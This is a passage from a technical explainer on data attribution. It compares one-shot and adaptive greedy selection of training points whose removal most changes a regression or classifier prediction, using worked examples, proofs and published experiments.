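The effect of the point at x = −2 reverses because removing x = 2 shifts the mean input. In the full data the mean input is 0, and the low output at x = −2 pulls the prediction at 2/3 down slightly. Without x = 2 the mean input is −0.5, so the test point is farther to the right of it. The low output at x = −2 now tilts the line enough to raise the prediction, and removing that point lowers it.

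The two-point formula gives a rough guide to when this happens. If two points both pull the prediction down and both have positive cross-leverage with the test point, a positive cross-leverage between them increases their joint effect and a negative one reduces it. Points on the same side of the data therefore tend to amplify each other's effects, while points at opposite ends tend to cancel.

Hu and colleagues prove that cancellation can also make selection by exact single effects fail. They again assume that all but two points lie on a line, and they require only that the two exceptions have a non-zero cross-leverage. For some p, these two points have the two largest single effects, both positive, so leverage-adjusted selection with k = 2 picks them, even though removing both does less than removing one of them.

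This theorem, too, depends on a test point chosen to fit the data. Hu and colleagues chose it because it makes most single effects negative, which simplifies the proofs. They note that the failures persist if the test point moves slightly. In the five-point example, cancellation makes one-shot selection fail at every test input between 1/3 and 1. If the test point follows the weighting rule, the failure occurs at every p between 1.4 and 3.

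Leverage-adjusted selection finds the best set when all cross-leverages are zero. But in a regression with an intercept, each point's leverage and its cross-leverages with all the other points add up to 1, so some of its cross-leverages must be nonzero unless its leverage is exactly 1. In practice, these matter when they are large among the points that could end up in the selected set.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

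Earlier experiments had given more encouraging results for influence scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the sum of a group's scores predicts the effect of removing the whole group. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, object recognition, and links between chemicals and diseases. For most datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data, and retrained the model without each one.

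They tried to make the task hard. Some groups were random, but others contained points with similar features, similar gradients or large influence on the same test point. The estimates still ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates also tended to be too small, often by a wide margin. (The exception was groups whose removal reduced the loss on a test point.)

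Koh and colleagues could not explain the high correlation in general. They proved that underestimation occurs in restricted cases, such as removing copies of one point, up to an error that shrinks as the penalty on large parameters grows. In one counterexample, with 120 training points and 60 features, they chose pairs of points and a test point for which the estimates barely correlated with a more accurate approximation and sometimes had the opposite sign. In another, they removed only copies of single points, and the estimates still ranked the removals poorly because the amount of underestimation depended on how much data remained in the same direction.

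Influence estimates understate the true effects most for points with high leverage and for clusters of points that mask one another, which are the points a search for the most influential set is meant to find. These uneven errors can change the ranking of points, and so the set chosen, whereas underestimating every effect by the same factor would not. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that influence estimates can correlate well with the true effects and still mislead about extreme points.

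A high Spearman correlation with the true ranking doesn't guarantee that a method identifies the most influential point. If a method ranks 1,001 points and orders 1,000 of them correctly relative to each other, but puts the most influential point last, the correlation is still 0.994.

Koh and colleagues' experiments compared estimates with retraining on groups chosen in advance, rather than looking for the set with the largest true effect. That is the right test for finding out what a particular hospital or annotator contributed to a model. But a search has to compare all possible sets, and an error on just one of them can make it fail.

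## How does adaptive greedy selection work, and when does it find the best set?

One-shot selection scores every point against the full dataset, and those scores go out of date as soon as the first point leaves. Adaptive greedy selection removes one point at a time and rescores the rest after each removal. To choose a set of at most k points, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the current data.
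2. Score every remaining point by the estimated or exact effect of removing it.
3. If no score is positive, stop.
4. Remove the point with the highest score and add it to the set.
5. If the set has k points, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Under the exact rule, the search skips step 3 and always continues until it has selected k points. An analyst who wants the smallest set that flips a prediction can instead stop as soon as the refitted model's prediction crosses the threshold.

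The scores can be influence scores or exact leave-one-out effects. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tests both versions, under the names Greedy AMIP and Greedy One-Exact. With exact scores, the first removal is the best single deletion and every later removal raises the target further, so the final set does at least as well as the best single deletion. One-shot selection can do worse than that deletion, as it did in the five-point example.

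Refitting also gives the actual value of the target after each removal, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the set's effect by adding up scores.

### The five-point example again

The first round removes x = 2, which leaves the line y = −0.1 + 0.3x and a prediction of 0.1. The second round then gives different scores:

| x | Residual, all five points | Residual without x = 2 | Exact effect, all five points | Exact effect without x = 2 |
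|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.133 | −0.100 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.076 | −0.076 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.150 | −0.052 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.305 | 0.400 |
| 2 | −1.0 | removed | 0.833 | removed |

The point at x = 1 had the most negative effect in the first round, but it is now the only point worth removing. In the full fit, the line passed 0.8 below this point, so the point pulled the line up. Without x = 2, the line tilts upwards and passes 0.2 above the point, so the point now pulls the line down. Its leverage also rises from 0.3 to 0.7 because it is now the rightmost point.

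Removing x = 1 raises the prediction by another 0.4, to 0.5, for a total rise of 1.233. This is the largest rise from any of the ten pairs. The other three pairs that include x = 2 raise the prediction by between 0.733 and 0.781, and no pair without x = 2 raises it by more than 0.4. One-shot selection chose x = −2 as the second point and raised the prediction by only 0.733. Even under the exact rule, one-shot selection would rank x = 1 last.

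With k = 3, the algorithm then removes x = 0, and the prediction rises to 1.667. This is also the best result for three deletions, but the line is now fitted to only two points, both far from the test point.

### Updating the fit instead of starting again

Refitting a linear regression from scratch after every removal would repeat a lot of work. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per point and a column of ones for the intercept. The coefficients and leverages all depend on the inverse of XᵀX. Deleting point m subtracts the matrix xₘxₘᵀ from XᵀX, and a formula that Sherman and Morrison published in 1950 gives the new inverse directly:

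(XᵀX − xₘxₘᵀ)⁻¹ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ + (XᵀX)⁻¹xₘxₘᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ / (1 − hₘₘ)

Statisticians call this a rank-one update, because the subtracted matrix comes from a single vector and so has rank one. The residuals and leverages of the remaining points follow from it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ + hᵢₘrₘ / (1 − hₘₘ)

hᵢⱼ′ = hᵢⱼ + hᵢₘhⱼₘ / (1 − hₘₘ)

In the example, x = 1 and x = 2 have a cross-leverage of 0.4. Removing x = 2 changes the residual at x = 1 to 0.8 + 0.4 × (−1)/0.4 = −0.2 and its leverage to 0.3 + 0.4²/0.4 = 0.7. Its cross-leverage with the test point rises from 0.267 to 0.6 in the same way. The formula for a single deletion then gives −0.6 × (−0.2)/0.3 = 0.4, as in the table. The point at x = −1 has zero cross-leverage with x = 2, so its residual and score stay the same.

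A program that updates these quantities each round, rather than recomputing them, needs only about n × d operations per round, for n points and d inputs. The implementation in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* refits the regression in each round and uses the shortcut only for the single-deletion scores, so it takes about k times as much computation as one-shot selection. If k is a fixed share of the data, doubling the dataset doubles both the number of rounds and the work in each, so the running time quadruples.

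On the paper's simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 inputs, Greedy AMIP took 63 seconds and Greedy One-Exact 76 seconds, against a few hundredths of a second for the one-shot methods. That is a factor of more than a thousand, but for most analysts a minute is an acceptable wait. (The solver-based rivals took between four minutes and more than an hour.)

The difference matters more for models without an exact shortcut. With 1,000 points and k = 10, exact scores require nearly 10,000 retrainings, because the model must be retrained once for every remaining point in each round. Influence scores require only one retraining per round.

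Even in linear regression, some targets have no formula for updating them after a deletion. One example is the statistical significance of the slave trade's effect on trust in Africa, which Kuschnig and colleagues tracked using a study with more than 20,000 survey responses. The standard errors allowed for links between people of the same ethnic group or district, and such errors have no updating formula. Kuschnig and colleagues recomputed them once per removal rather than once per candidate, which made the search feasible but its scores inexact.

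### From finding outliers to finding influential sets

Welsch and Kuh suggested stepwise removal in 1977, and set it out in their 1980 book with Belsley, to deal with masking in outlier detection. Other statisticians later developed similar procedures for data with several outliers. All of these procedures are meant to find points that are unusual in general. Hu and colleagues point out that an influential set, unlike an outlier in this sense, depends on a particular quantity of interest.

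In 2021, soon after Broderick and colleagues published AMIP, Kuschnig and colleagues adapted the stepwise procedure to score each point by its effect on a chosen quantity, such as one regression coefficient. They compared three algorithms. Algorithm 0 works like AMIP. Algorithm 1 uses the same ranking but refits the model to measure the actual effect of removing each set. Algorithm 2 is adaptive greedy selection.

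Algorithm 1 improves on Algorithm 0 only by measuring the effect correctly. Any further improvement from Algorithm 2 comes from choosing better points, so comparing all three algorithms shows how much each change helps.

In one application, Kuschnig and colleagues used data on 124 countries, in which poverty rates fell faster in countries that started out poorer. They asked how many countries one would have to remove to overturn this result. Algorithm 0 found no such set, even after excluding more than half of the sample. Algorithm 1 found one with 64 countries, and Algorithm 2 found one with 26. Both benefits were therefore large here. Kuschnig and colleagues conclude that overturning the result requires removing at least 20 per cent of the countries, and that the result is fairly robust. However, a greedy search can't establish that minimum, because it might have missed a smaller set that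 also works.

Kuschnig and colleagues report that, in a microcredit trial in Ethiopia with 3,113 households, Algorithm 0 needed 117 deletions to produce a statistically significant effect with the opposite sign, while Algorithm 2 needed only 13. They also note that Algorithm 1 came close to Algorithm 2 across the seven microcredit trials they studied. Most of the gap must therefore come from adding up scores rather than from the lack of adaptive selection, and refitting alone would have closed most of it.

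They also built a small dataset to show how the choice of points can go wrong. It has 50 points, including two groups of three that both push the slope upwards. All three algorithms remove the more extreme group first. Algorithms 0 and 1 then remove points that barely affect the slope, and don't start on the second group until the 36th removal. Algorithm 2 removes the second group immediately after the first. Once the extreme group is gone, the line no longer passes near the second group, so the residuals there grow and the scores rise.

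The same thing happened in the data on rugged terrain and development in 170 countries. A 2022 revision of the paper searched for the countries behind the difference between Africa and the rest of the world. The Seychelles came first in both rankings. After its removal, several other countries became more influential than they were in the full data, and the adaptive search then selected Lesotho, Rwanda, Eswatini and the Comoros. Removing these five countries changes the sign of the estimated difference. Only two of the five were in the top five of the original ranking, and Algorithm 0 estimated that it would take 20 removals to change the sign.

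To see how general the advantage is, Kuschnig and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 points from each of four processes. Three of the processes included some high-leverage points, and the fourth was an ordinary regression. Algorithm 2 never produced a smaller change than the other two algorithms. With two removals, it usually tied with Algorithm 1. With ten, it was strictly better in about 90 per cent of the datasets from the ordinary regression and in at least 94 per cent of those from each other process.

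In the ordinary regression, which had no special group of points to find, Algorithms 1 and 2 changed the slope by similar amounts on average. Adaptive selection almost always finds a somewhat better set once k is large enough, but the improvement is large mainly when the data contain points that mask one another.

### A guarantee for pairs

None of these comparisons establishes that adaptive selection finds the best possible set, but Hu and colleagues prove that it does in one situation. They use the same family of data as for their results on one-shot selection, in which all but two points, called a and b, lie exactly on a line and the test input is a weighted average of the inputs of a and b.

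The theorem assumes that removing either a or b alone raises the prediction, but that removing both raises it less than removing b alone. This effect, called cancellation, makes one-shot selection fail with k = 2. The theorem also assumes that b belongs to the best set of at most two points. Under these conditions, adaptive selection with exact scores finds that set.

The five-point example satisfies all of this, with x = −2 as a and x = 2 as b.

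The proof follows the algorithm through its two rounds. In this family of data, no point on the line has a positive effect by itself, and cancellation implies that b has a larger effect than a. The first round therefore removes b. Write A′(i) for the updated score of point i, which is the exact effect of removing it once b has gone. Hu and colleagues show that this score has two useful properties:

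- **Sign consistency:** A′(i) is positive exactly when removing b and i together does more than removing b alone.
- **Order preservation:** among the points on the line, A′(i) ranks the points in the same order as A({b, i}), the effect of removing each one together with b.

If no second deletion would help, every updated score is negative or zero and the algorithm correctly stops with b alone. If one would help, the best partner for b has the highest score. Cancellation rules out a, so the partner must be one of the points on the line.

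Hu and colleagues derive both properties by writing out the leverages. There is also a shorter route, because the updated score is by definition the difference between two removal effects:

A′(i) = A({b, i}) − A({b})

The last term is the same for every i, so ranking points by A′(i) also ranks them by their joint effect with b. The second round therefore finds the best partner for whichever point was removed first, as long as retraining has a definite result and the scores are exact. This doesn't depend on the straight line, the special test point or linear regression. The special data are needed only to show that one-shot selection can fail where adaptive selection succeeds.

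Whether the algorithm finds the best set then depends mostly on the remaining assumption, that the best single deletion belongs to that set. The algorithm never puts a point back, so if the first removal is wrong, no later round can correct it. This happens with tight clusters, such as the two pairs of copies in the earlier example of masking. Adaptive selection first removes a copy from the pair with the larger single effect, so it can no longer select the pair with the larger joint effect. The theorem doesn't indicate how often real data have this structure.

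Hu and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at pairs. It is unclear how to define cancellation for three or more points, and proving that a set is best requires comparing it with all the others, whose number grows rapidly with k.

A third round finds the best point to add to the chosen pair, but the best set of three might not contain that pair. If the best sets are nested at every size up to k, exact adaptive selection finds all of them, provided it doesn't stop early. If they aren't nested, it must miss at least one. For some simple problems, such as estimating an average treatment effect in a randomised experiment, Konrad and Kuschnig have since developed an efficient method that finds the best set without relying on nesting.

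### Experiments with regression and classification

Hu and colleagues also compared the two methods in experiments. For each test point, each method chose a set of up to k training points, and the researchers refitted the model without that set. They report the average removal effect across test points and the winning rate, which is the share of test points for which one method's set had a larger effect than the other's.

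The artificial dataset has 1,000 points with ten inputs each. Nine hundred of them follow a linear rule exactly. The other hundred form two clusters of 50 at the same corner of the input space, one with outputs above the rule and the other with outputs below it. The two methods performed about equally well when k was under 50, and adaptive selection did clearly better when k was over 50.

The timing fits the cancellation explanation. While both clusters are present, they pull the fit in opposite directions. Once a search has removed all of one cluster, nothing offsets the other's pull, and the original scores no longer describe the remaining points. Hu and colleagues designed the data to produce this effect, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but can't show how common it is.

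The two real datasets were not built to favour either method. One contains 1,030 concrete samples, and the task is to predict a sample's strength from eight features with linear regression. The one-shot method used leverage-adjusted scores, so inaccurate scores for single points can't explain any difference between the methods.

The other, Waveform, is a standard classification dataset with 21 features. Hu and colleagues kept two of its three classes, which left 3,254 examples, and fitted a logistic regression. The target was the model's log-odds for the correct class, and the one-shot method was AMIP. Adaptive selection had to refit the model in every round because logistic regression has no exact updating formula, but the whole experiment took only two minutes.

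Adaptive selection did better on both datasets, at every k and on both measures. A further test on a small neural network, which removed five points per round, gave the same result. The Waveform experiment suggests that adaptive selection can also help with models that lack exact scores.

Each experiment used only 50 test points, and Hu and colleagues report no error bars. The winning rate compares the two methods only with each other. Nobody knows the best sets for these datasets, so both methods could be far from them.

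### Tests on genes, houses and birds

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* asks a more practical question. If removing less than 1 per cent of a dataset can reverse the sign of a coefficient, does a method find a set that does so? Rescoring had already found the right points in the paper's two artificial datasets with small distant groups, where both one-shot methods failed. The paper then turns to real data:

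| Data | Points | Deletions allowed | Coefficient on all the data | Refit after AMIP's choice | Refit after adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in mouse brain cells | 65,539 | 656 | 0.536 | 0.355 | −0.003 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 340 | 3 | 207.78 | 39.76 | −6.67 |
| Saltmarsh sparrows | 130 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

The mouse data give the clearest result. The regression relates the activity of one gene, Gad1, to that of another, Vip. Both adaptive versions reversed the slope by removing 172 cells, or 0.26 per cent of the data. The one-shot methods, with or without leverage adjustment, removed 656 cells and still left the slope well above zero.

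The slope is less robust than the size of the dataset suggests, because 99.5 per cent of the Vip readings are zero and the slope depends heavily on the roughly 330 cells with any Vip activity. A set of 172 cells is tiny compared with the whole dataset, but it is about half the size of this group.

In the housing data, the regression predicts a house's sale price from the area of its swimming pool. Most houses have no pool. The researchers kept every house with a pool and a random sample of the others, so that three houses would make up roughly 1 per cent of the data. Removing the three houses that adaptive selection chose turned the slope negative, while both one-shot methods left it positive. The one-shot methods also fail on the full dataset, even at a limit of 0.2 per cent, so the sampling did not cause the failure.

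Adaptive selection has no advantage in the sparrow data, because removing one bird is enough and the first round is identical to one-shot selection. The example still shows the value of refitting. AMIP picked the right bird but predicted that the coefficient would stay negative, at −0.401, whereas refitting without that bird gave a positive coefficient of 0.399.

For the same reason, rescoring doesn't help when the first score is wrong and only one point may be deleted, so Greedy AMIP fails on the artificial dataset with a single extreme outlier, just as AMIP does. Greedy One-Exact was the only method to pass every test in the paper, which recommends it, along with plotting the data, to anyone who has enough computing time. It takes about a minute on ordinary regressions with up to about 75,000 points and 50 inputs.

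This perfect record is partly due to how the researchers chose the tests. They included a real-data result only if at least one of the methods had found a small set that could reverse it. If every method had missed the decisive points in a dataset, the result would have looked robust and they would have left it out. They did look for realistic cases in which Greedy One-Exact fails and found none, although they could construct artificial ones.

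## How many points should be removed before the scores are recomputed?

Adaptive greedy selection removes one or more points, refits the model, rescores the remaining points and repeats. The step size, l, is the number of points removed before each rescoring. If l = 1, the search is fully adaptive because it rescores after every removal. If l = k, where k is the total number of points to remove, it takes them all from the first ranking, which is one-shot selection. A search for 50 points with l = 5 makes ten rankings and takes the top five points from each.

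In linear regression, the scores can usually be recomputed after every removal. Kuschnig and colleagues removed survey responses one at a time from the data on the slave trade and trust, and after 656 removals the estimated effect on trust in relatives was significant with the opposite sign. The number of points removed at each step matters more when every refit requires retraining a neural network.

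### What the rounds cost

A search for k points takes k/l rounds, rounded up. If the researchers average M networks and study T test points, the total is about

number of retrainings = (k/l) × M × T

M appears because neural network training is partly random, so researchers often average several networks to reduce the variation. T appears because each test point has its own most influential set, so each needs its own search. The searches can all start from the same trained networks, but after the first round they have removed different points and can no longer share models. The last retraining in each search is used only to measure the effect of removing the finished set.

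The compute required is proportional to 1/l, so the first increases in l reduce it the most. For k = 50, raising l from 1 to 5 cuts 40 rounds, while raising it from 5 to 10 cuts only five more.

### What a larger step misses

Within each round, the search scores every point independently, so it can select two points whose effects cancel.

This happens in the five-point example. With k = 2 and l = 2, the search removes x = 2 and x = −2 and raises the prediction by 0.733. With l = 1, it rescores after removing x = 2, removes x = 1 instead of x = −2, and raises the prediction by 1.233. Later rounds can't make up the difference, because the three points left by the l = 2 search lie exactly on the line y = 0, so their residuals and scores are all zero. With k = 3, the l = 2 search would still stop after two removals, whereas the l = 1 search would raise the prediction by 2.4.

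How inaccurate the scores become between recomputations depends on the leverage of the removed points. Suppose a regression dataset contains many copies of one point, each with leverage 0.01. After four copies are removed, the residual at a fifth is about 4 per cent larger than it was originally. After 49 are removed, the residual at the fiftieth is about 96 per cent larger. Recomputing the scores after every five removals would keep them nearly up to date, while one-shot selection would choose the fiftieth copy using a residual about half the correct size.

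The formula for the exact effect of removing a set gives a more general check. If the leverages of the points in a batch add up to 0.05, removing the batch changes their residuals, taken together, by at most about 5 per cent. In the five-point example, the leverages of the two end points add up to 1.2, so the check gives no useful bound. A step size that is safe in one round may therefore be too large in another.

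The best time to rescore also depends on how the influential points are grouped. In Kuschnig and colleagues' 50-point dataset, a search with l = 3 would remove the first group of three and then rescore in time to find the second, but a search with l = 6 would miss the second group. In Hu and colleagues' artificial data, which had two clusters of 50, adaptive selection outperformed greedy selection only after 50 removals, so rescoring once at that point might have given much of the benefit. But an analyst with real data doesn't know the group sizes in advance.

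### Why a smaller step can do worse

When removing k = 2 points using exact scores, recomputing after the first removal (l = 1) never does worse than removing both points at once (l = 2), because both methods remove the same first point and l = 1 then finds the best second point to remove with it. This guarantee does not hold for k ≥ 3.

Take a regression with two unrelated inputs, where the target is the sum of the two slopes. Points a and d affect only the first slope. Points b and c are identical, each with leverage 0.4, and affect only the second. Suppose removing a alone raises the target by 10, removing either b or c alone raises it by 9, and removing d alone raises it by 8. After a is removed, removing d raises it by another 9.5. Removing b and c together raises it by 54, six times the effect of removing one copy, because each copy masks the other.

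With k = 3 and l = 3, the search removes a, b and c from the first ranking and raises the target by 64. With l = 1, it removes a, then d (because 9.5 is greater than 9), then one of the copies, for a total of 28.5. Removing d was the best choice at that step, but it left only one removal for the two copies, and the algorithm never puts a point back. With l = 2, the search also reaches 64, because it removes a and one copy in the first round and then the other copy, which has become far more important.

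I chose these numbers to make the reversal large.

 The example doesn't establish how often real data behave this way.

Rescoring can also add noise when the model is a neural network. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared influence scores from pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data or the batch size. For 200 test examples, the scores were very sensitive to all of these choices. They also changed a lot with small changes to the damping, a constant added to stabilise the inverse Hessian, even when the Hessian was exact.

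If one point is removed per round (l = 1), selecting 50 points takes 50 noisy rankings, and a mediocre point has 50 chances to come first by luck. But a good point that gets an unlucky score in one round can recover in the next, so the net effect of the noise isn't obvious. Averaging over more networks reduces the noise but, like rescoring more often, requires more retraining. Ten rounds with five networks each take 50 retrainings per test point, as do 50 rounds with one network.

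### Five images at a time on MNIST

Hu and colleagues used an intermediate step size in their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained on 5,000 images and studied 50 test images. Their two-layer network had 128 hidden units and reached about 93 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. The target function was the log-odds of the correct digit, so they searched for training images whose removal would make the network more confident in the right answer.

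They trained five networks from the same starting weights but with different random seeds, and averaged their influence scores. One-shot selection took up to 50 images from the first averaged ranking. Adaptive selection took the top five, retrained all five networks without them, and repeated this until it had 50 images, or 1 per cent of the training data. They measured the effect of removal as the average change in the target across the five networks.

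An influence score requires the inverse of the Hessian. This small network has 101,770 parameters, so its full Hessian has more than ten billion entries. Hu and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that George and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works in three steps:

1. It ignores the curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block for each layer.
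2. It approximates each block with two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the first layer, these have 785 and 128 rows, while the full block has 100,480.
3. It finds the main directions of the two small matrices, combines them, and measures the size of the training gradients along each combined direction. These measurements replace the less accurate curvature values that the two matrices imply.

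Inverting the result then mostly requires dividing by one number per direction. Both search methods used EK-FAC scores, so the approximation affects both sides of the comparison.

Hu and colleagues also saved time with warm starts. After each removal, they continued training each network from its weights in the previous round instead of its original starting weights. Training then converged in 8 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 30. Together with the larger step, this cut the experiment's total training from 375,000 epochs to 20,000.

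In a model with a single best fit, a warm start changes only how long training takes. Rubinstein and Hopkins used a very strict stopping rule in their logistic regressions so that the result would not depend on the initial weights. A neural network can converge to different weights from different starting points, and a warm-started one may retain some influence from the removed images. Hu and colleagues don't compare the sets selected with warm and cold starts.

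Adaptive selection had the larger average removal effect at every k, and also the higher winning rate. In the plots on Hu and colleagues' poster, the average effects range from roughly 1 to 2.75. A rise of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of the correct digit by 2.7, and a rise of 2.75 by about 16. The winning rates range from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, so one-shot selection still found the better set for a substantial minority of test images.

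Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave the same overall result, although the winning rate fluctuated. This check is useful because there were only 50 test images, so each image changes the winning rate by two percentage points.

### The bill for smaller steps

One round for one test image took roughly 200 seconds. Ten rounds for each of 50 images therefore take 100,000 seconds, which matches the 28 hours that Hu and colleagues report. At the same rate, other step sizes would cost:

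| Step size | Rounds per test image | Retrainings in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12,500 | 139 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,500 | 28 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,250 | 14 |
| 25 | 2 | 500 | 6 |
| 50 | 1 | 250 | 3 |

Only the experiment in the l = 5 row was actually run. The last row is probably too high, since one-shot selection needs retraining only to measure its result. The experiment used about 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, which ruled out processing several test images in parallel. At l = 1, a single run would have taken nearly six days, about as long as all five seeds took together at l = 5.

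Hu and colleagues fix the step size l at 5 and report no comparison with other values. Their experiment gives good evidence that ten rankings work better than one on this task. It does not show how much accuracy is lost by using l = 5 instead of l = 1, or whether two or three rankings would have been enough. The official code, sleepymalc's *MISS* on GitHub, lets users set the step size. Its sample commands for adaptive selection all use 5, and the repository lists no results for other values.

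### Evidence from other experiments

The most direct comparison of step sizes comes from privacy research. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It removed the 5,000 examples most exposed to these attacks from a dataset of 50,000, either all at once or in 50 rounds of 100, re-identifying the most exposed examples before each round. Attacks on the remaining data worked almost equally well in both cases, and more than 80 per cent of the examples removed all at once were also removed in the stepwise version.

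This suggests that rescoring can waste computing time, but the researchers ranked examples by their own exposure, whereas a most influential set depends on the joint effect of its members on one prediction. Up to 1,000 of the 5,000 examples still differed between the two versions, and if a prediction depends on a few dozen points, those examples could include all of them. The smallest step was also 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about l = 1.

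Yang and colleagues' study of text classifiers suggests the opposite. They first used one-shot scores to find a set whose removal should flip a prediction. They then updated the model's parameters to approximate removing that set, rescored its members, and looked for a smaller set among them, repeating these steps until they could find none. This method shrinks one candidate set instead of building a set in batches, so it has no step size in the usual sense, but the results show what a few extra rescorings can achieve.

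The procedure needed only 2.3 passes on average. Across five datasets and two kinds of text features, the average set was between 31 and 72 per cent smaller than with one-shot scoring:

| Data and features | Average set size, one-shot | Average set size, with rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 247 | 151 |
| Essays, word counts | 352 | 134 |
| Essays, BERT features | 484 | 135 |
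| Emotions, word counts | 500 | 345 |
| Tweets, BERT features | 858 | 569 |

These averages cover only the test points for which a method found a set, and some of the sets did not flip the prediction when Yang and colleagues retrained the model without them. For tweets, where the classifier's inputs were internal representations from the language model BERT, rescoring found a set for 90 per cent of test points, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68 per cent. For movie reviews, where the inputs were word counts, both figures were 78 per cent. The classifiers were logistic regressions, so the reduction in computation may not carry over to neural networks.

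A search that removes points in batches is adaptive only if it recomputes the scores between batches. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) removed training examples in batches of 5 per cent, up to half the data, and retrained the model after each batch to measure the damage. But the order of removal came from a single ranking made at the start. In the terms used here, this is one-shot selection at ten different values of k.

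### Rescoring without retraining

Removing many points before recomputing the scores is useful mainly because retraining takes a lot of compute. Some recent methods avoid having to choose how many to remove by updating the scores after every pick without retraining the model.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the remaining scores after each pick when choosing examples to add to a training set. Before the search, the method computes how each candidate would shift the parameters and how the target curves in response to that shift. The adjustments penalise candidates whose effects overlap with those of examples already chosen and require only simple products of stored vectors. When used to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat the earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks.

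The correction depends on the curvature of the target function. A linear regression's prediction is linear in the parameters, so it has no curvature, the correction is zero, and the method reduces to ordinary influence scores. The method would therefore not prevent the cancellation in the five-point example.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also pick examples one at a time, using rank-one updates like those in linear regression. Their score measures how much an example reduces uncertainty about a prediction, so near-duplicates of an example already chosen add little. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible value of this score. But the score doesn't depend on the outputs of the training points, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the removal effect.

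For some simple regression problems, Konrad and Kuschnig avoid a step size altogether by reselecting all k points in each round.

### Choosing a step size

In linear regression with up to tens of thousands of points, removing one point at a time (l = 1) is the sensible default, since the only method that passed every test in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* does this. If the dataset is too large for that, checking the combined leverage of each batch is a way to decide when to rescore that takes little computation.

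For models that need retraining, none of these studies plots the removal effect against the step size for a single prediction. The results of Hu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues suggest that rescoring at least a few times is better than not rescoring, but they don't show that a particular value, such as l = 5, is best.

An analyst can choose the step size by running a small trial on their own model. On MNIST, trying l = 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 on five test images would take about 19 hours, less than the original experiment. If smaller steps increase the removal effect by no more than it varies between random seeds, a larger step is good enough for the remaining test images. A smaller step can also do worse, so it makes sense to keep whichever set has the largest effect after retraining. That effect should then be measured again with new seeds, because picking the largest of several noisy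 measurements tends to overestimate it.

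## When does adaptive greedy selection fail, and what finds a better set?

Whatever the step size, adaptive greedy selection keeps every point it selects, so its sets are nested, meaning that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The best sets of each size need not be nested. For example, the best pair can leave out the best single point, and a search that starts with that point then cannot reach the best pair.

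The guarantee for pairs that Hu and colleagues proved avoids this problem by assuming that the best single deletion belongs to the best pair.

### A second worked example

A line through the origin fitted to the five points (1, −7), (2, −4), (2, −4), (1, 6) and (1, 6) has slope −1. The goal is to raise the slope by deleting points.

For this model, as before, the rise from removing a set is W/G, where W is the sum of wᵢ = −xᵢrᵢ over the removed points and G is the remaining curvature, the sum of cᵢ = xᵢ² over the points that are left. The five points have a total curvature of 11.

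| Point | Residual | w | c | Rise from removing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −7) | −6 | 6 | 1 | 6/10 = 0.600 |
| (2, −4), each copy | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| (1, 6), each copy | 7 | −7 | 1 | −7/10 = −0.700 |

Adaptive selection removes (1, −7) first because this raises the slope by 0.600, slightly more than the 0.571 from removing one copy of (2, −4). It then removes one copy of (2, −4), which brings the total rise to (6 + 4)/(11 − 1 − 4) = 1.667. Removing both copies of (2, −4) would have raised the slope by (4 + 4)/(11 − 8) = 2.667.

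The copies mask each other. Together they supply 8 of the 11 units of curvature, so after both are removed, the two points at (1, 6) mostly determine the fit.

Rescoring doesn't help here, because the mistake comes in the first round, when every score is exact and up to date. One-shot selection picks the same pair, with or without the leverage adjustment.

With a third deletion, adaptive selection catches up:

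| Points removed | Adaptive selection | Rise | Best set | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −7) | 0.600 | (1, −7) | 0.600 |
| 2 | (1, −7) and one copy of (2, −4) | 1.667 | both copies of (2, −4) | 2.667 |
| 3 | (1, −7) and both copies of (2, −4) | 7.000 | (1, −7) and both copies of (2, −4) | 7.000 |

The best single point to remove is missing from the best set of size two but belongs to the best set of size three. Selecting a point too early does no harm at larger sizes if the point belongs to the best set at those sizes. If it never does, every larger set the search selects includes a wasted deletion.

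### Turning the search into a few sorts

When the removal effect is a ratio like W/G, Konrad and Kuschnig's method can search all sets of k points without listing them. It uses Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios.

A ratio is awkward because a point's contribution depends on which other points are in the set. Suppose, though, that we only want to know whether some set gives a rise above a particular number η. Since G is positive, W/G is greater than η exactly when W − ηG is greater than zero. That difference does split into separate contributions. With T for the curvature of all the points together,

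W − ηG = Σ (wᵢ + ηcᵢ) − ηT, summed over the removed points

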